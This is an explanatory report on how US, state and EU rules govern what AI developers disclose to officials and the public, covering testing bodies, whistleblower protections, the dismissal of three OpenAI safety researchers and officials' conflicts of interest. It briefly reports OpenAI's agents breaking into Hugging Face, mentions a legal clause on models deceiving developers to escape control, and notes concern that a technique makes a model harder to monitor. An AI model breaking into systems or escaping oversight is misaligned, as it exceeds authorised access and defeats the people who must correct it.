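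Many people inside the companies use what they know to argue for stricter rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Meta, urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Some were publicly contradicting their employers, and those who held shares stood to lose money if regulation hurt the business, which makes them more believable than a lobbyist. But confidentiality agreements limited the evidence they could offer, so Newsom had to take much of what they said on trust, and he vetoed the bill.

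Researchers have gained leverage since then because they are expensive to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), citing Axios, describes researchers publicly criticising their employers' decisions and pushing executives towards more government oversight. The article links this pressure to Brockman dropping plans for a further $25 million, apparently in political spending. That sum is more than Anthropic gave Public First Action in February.

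## Rules that make AI companies tell governments and the public what they know

For about a year, US developers had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also made developers share their safety test results. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Since then California and the European Union have started to require some disclosure, and New York will follow in January 2027. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

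### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents.

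The report on a new model gives its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. A company that already includes this information in its system card meets the requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public therefore gets the information by release day, but usually not much sooner.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The statutory text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. A model that reduced the value of software companies by $1 trillion therefore wouldn't count, and the law leaves out much of what a trader would like to know.

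The most unusual duty is to report on the risks of using models internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it gives the office in writing. This is slow compared with the time between staff getting recent models and the public announcement. If a developer assesses a new model at a random point in the quarter, the office waits six or seven weeks on average for the summary. If Anthropic had sent its last summary on 20 February, just before its staff got Claude Mythos Preview, the next might not have been due until 20 May, six weeks after the model was publicly announced.

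Even then, only the state learns of it, because developers submit these summaries confidentially. GovBuddy's *SB 53* notes that reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from California's public records law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in could still have qualified under a clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, whether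 or not the law required a report.

New York's RAISE Act won't apply until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. The act's duties resemble California's, but developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. According to Davis Polk, they must also file disclosures with the state.

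The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. A company that wanted to hide an important result would probably worry more about bad publicity, or investors suing over a misleading report, than about the fines.

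### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, which is a far stronger incentive to comply than either state's penalties. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

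The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. For a model meant for the European market, the notice can be due before training has finished. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so the same rule would have given officials at least that much warning. But they would have learned only that a very large model was coming, since the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do.

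Most of the detail on how companies report under the EU's AI Act is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, if it badly disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

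Officials learn more under the European approach than under California's, and the public learns less. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU calls for disclosure directly to regulators, while California calls for much of it to be published online.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of new models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

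The 30 days end when partners get the model, and the public may wait much longer. Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners on 7 April. If the order had been in force, officials could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff first got it, and the public still wouldn't have had it at all. The order sets no penalty for not taking part and says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

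The public can't read the framework. The White House finished it in early August 2026 without disclosing the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who may see it among the things the public didn't know. The framework was meant to keep the government better informed, but because it is undisclosed, it also gives people who have read it an advantage over those who haven't.

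Critics doubt that participation is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it didn't get approval for a broad launch until about 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the export controls made every later request an implicit threat. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument fairly well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more neutral and raises the opposite concern, that the government will miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

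### What the rules miss

| Kind of foreknowledge | What officials learn | What the public learns | What no rule reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | US: advance notice from developers that take part. EU: that a very large model is in training | The date, in California's report at release | Any advance notice to the public |
| Measured abilities | EU: a risk report at about the time of release. California: summaries of risks from internal use. US: hacking ability, if the developer takes part | A summary of tests for catastrophic risk, at release | Most commercial abilities, such as coding or legal work |
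| Research results | Nothing, unless they bear on a listed risk | Nothing | Nearly all of them |
| Commercial deals | Nothing | Nothing under AI law, though listed companies have duties to shareholders | Nearly all deals by private companies |
| Safety and security findings | Incidents, within 24 hours to 15 days depending on the law | In California, anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Flaws found in other companies' software; most dangerous findings that lead to no incident |

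Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters, so they do little about financial advantage. But they also leave gaps in safety. They didn't clearly require Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the NSA about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, because a mathematical discovery isn't an incident and the companies hadn't released the models that made it. The companies reported the weaknesses voluntarily, but a less cooperative developer might have kept quiet.

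### Government testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, but neither can compel a developer to hand one over. In agreements signed in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US body access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for US review and the White House was urging Meta to join them.

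Testers often get access to models late. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, according to Time, and the institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In three days, a tester can run an existing set of questions but has little time to investigate a surprising answer.

The UK institute is also better funded. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Congress gave the US body $10 million for 2024, about an eighth as much, though the US body can borrow experts from other agencies. Its first director left in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed it that June, dropping the word "safety".

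Developers heavily influence what the two bodies publish. In late 2024 the bodies issued joint reports on tests they had run before the release of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model and the o1 report about two weeks after, so officials' early access gave the public no information before release. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly gave results combined across models. CAISI can be blunter about Chinese open-weight models because it can download them without making commitments to anyone.

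The classified tests in the June order will probably widen this gap. Agencies may share the results with developers, so a company could learn how its model compares with its earlier ones on the NSA's tests, while investors, state legislators and most of Congress could not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting such results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Publishing the test questions would spoil them for future tests and might help attackers, but publishing a yearly count of models tested, days of access and failures would do neither.

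### Employees who want to speak

Staff can disclose some of what the rules miss if the law protects them. But whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worries AI workers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees made this point in a 2024 open letter, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those channels failed.

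Confidentiality agreements were part of their complaint. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press exposed this, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality agreements are still enforceable, and companies need them to protect research. But SEC Rule 21F-17 bans any company, listed or private, from using one to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. An employee who thinks their company hid a failed model when writing its prospectus can therefore take the evidence to the SEC.

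SB 53 goes further, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel and update them each month on the inquiry into their report. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger doesn't get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law may help if the engineer reports a crime.

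The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in that it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when regulators have failed to act.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The most public test of these protections began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety teams. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

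When OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Rumours then spread inside the company. A week later, the three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

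Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been trying to get several developers to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable to humans, and he maintains that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and supported it.

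Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which she could access for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked for it to be removed, but found that the IT department hadn't done so. According to the letter, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model might make the model harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their work. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

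OpenAI rejected this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. METR declined to comment.

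Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't described any violation in detail, as Forlini (2026) also noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Employers often avoid such details for legal reasons, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so Korbak could have followed normal practice and still shared something that a written policy forbade.

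SB 53 might not help them even if their account is accurate. All three probably held jobs the law covers, but METR is a private organisation, and sending it information isn't a report to the attorney general. A court would consider whether any of them had warned a manager about a specific danger and lost their job because of it. Korbak instead complains that OpenAI dismissed him for doing what it had asked him to do.

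The dispute matters for disclosure because outside investigators depend on staff being willing to answer questions. In a letter that September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI may have limited METR's audit and that the agents' operation was wider than the company had acknowledged. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Staff who don't know what they may tell such evaluators will probably tell them less. OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort by writing down what staff may share, as the three researchers asked.

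### Officials become insiders too

Rules that require companies to inform officials early give those officials foreknowledge. Under the June order, these officials include staff at the NSA, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI. Officials who can delay a launch know even more about its timing than the developer does. In late June 2026, anyone who knew that the government would ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 could have bet against a public release by the end of the month. OpenAI's staff couldn't have made that bet with confidence until the request arrived. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a bet.

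The order calls for "insider-risk" and nondisclosure terms to protect the models. It doesn't mention trading, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the government has banned people with access from trading AI shares or contracts on release dates.

Officials must follow the usual insider-trading law and some extra rules. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees owe a duty of trust to the government and the public, so they can't trade on what they learn at work. Ethics regulations forbid executive-branch staff to use nonpublic information for private gain. The Commodity Exchange Act also bans federal employees from trading swaps and futures on confidential government information. Prosecutors used this ban against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid. If contracts on AI releases are swaps, the ban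 would also cover an official who used such information to bet on one.

The STOCK Act also requires members of Congress and senior officials to report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, which is longer than the 30 days of early access in the June order. An official could buy shares on the first day of testing and still file on time two weeks after partners received the model. The standard penalty for filing late is $200. Most of the scientists who run the tests aren't senior enough to have to file public reports.

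Passing on government plans may be harder to punish than trading on a company's secrets. Hedge funds traded on tips about planned cuts to Medicare payments, but in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court threw out the resulting fraud convictions, holding that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation weren't property. The jury had already acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading. A leaked test score would probably count as property, because it belongs to the developer and has commercial value, but a government's leaked decision to block a model might not.

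Researchers disagree about how much officials gain from such knowledge. *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found that members of Congress did slightly worse than the market between 2004 and 2008. *“Captain Gains” on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) found that members who rose to leadership positions then beat comparable colleagues by up to 47 percentage points a year. There were few such leaders, so a handful of very good investments could explain much of the difference. But the finding makes sense if foreknowledge is valuable mainly to the people who control the timetable.

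### Officials with stakes in AI companies

An official who already holds an investment can profit from a decision without trading. The main US safeguard is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which forbids executive-branch employees to take part in matters that would directly affect their own investments or those of a spouse. To comply, they can sell the investment, step aside or obtain a waiver. Holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies are exempt, but stakes in private companies are not, and until recently most of the leading AI developers were private. The law doesn't cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

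In early 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One of the officials behind the decision, Emil Michael, had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor, according to financial disclosures described in Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival*. Whether he broke the law depends on whether he still held the stake when he took part in the decision and whether he had a waiver. The stake also doesn't establish his motive, since the Pentagon and Anthropic had a real disagreement about military use.

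The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers after he agreed to sell many of his holdings, and Sacks denied using his position to benefit himself. Many of the 449 companies may do little more than use AI in their products, so the count may overstate the conflict. It is also hard to find people who understand AI companies but have never owned a stake in one.

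Early access makes such conflicts more serious. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. A public framework would at least let people check whether the government had applied the same test to both models.

### Whether earlier disclosure is worth the cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish sooner. One is that publishing can help competitors, because a rival learns a good deal just from knowing that something is possible, even without the method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI publicly showed a reasoning model, although it is unclear how much the example sped up DeepSeek's work. Another reason is security. It would have been reckless to publish the details of unfixed flaws that Mythos had found.

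Finally, telling more people in confidence makes leaks more likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given month, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39 percent.

With 1,000 people it is 63 percent. The Congressional Research Service raises the related concern that pooling sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

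These objections apply much more strongly to methods and unfixed flaws than to a summary of what a model can do. They are also better arguments against private disclosure to many officials than against telling everyone at once. A confidential briefing gives the insiders' advantage to more people instead of ending it, as a public announcement would. Governments will still need some confidential briefings so that they can prepare for a dangerous model before its release. They could reduce the harm as companies can, by recording who knows and barring those people from trading until the information is public.

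A law could also require developers to publish summary test results within, say, 30 days of opening a model to most of their staff. The deadline for Mythos would have been 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model and the same day that Fortune reported its existence after a leak. A 12-day head start might be very valuable to a trader but of little use to a legislator. But the same rule would have revealed GPT-4's abilities months earlier, and it would become much more useful if developers started keeping their best models to themselves again.
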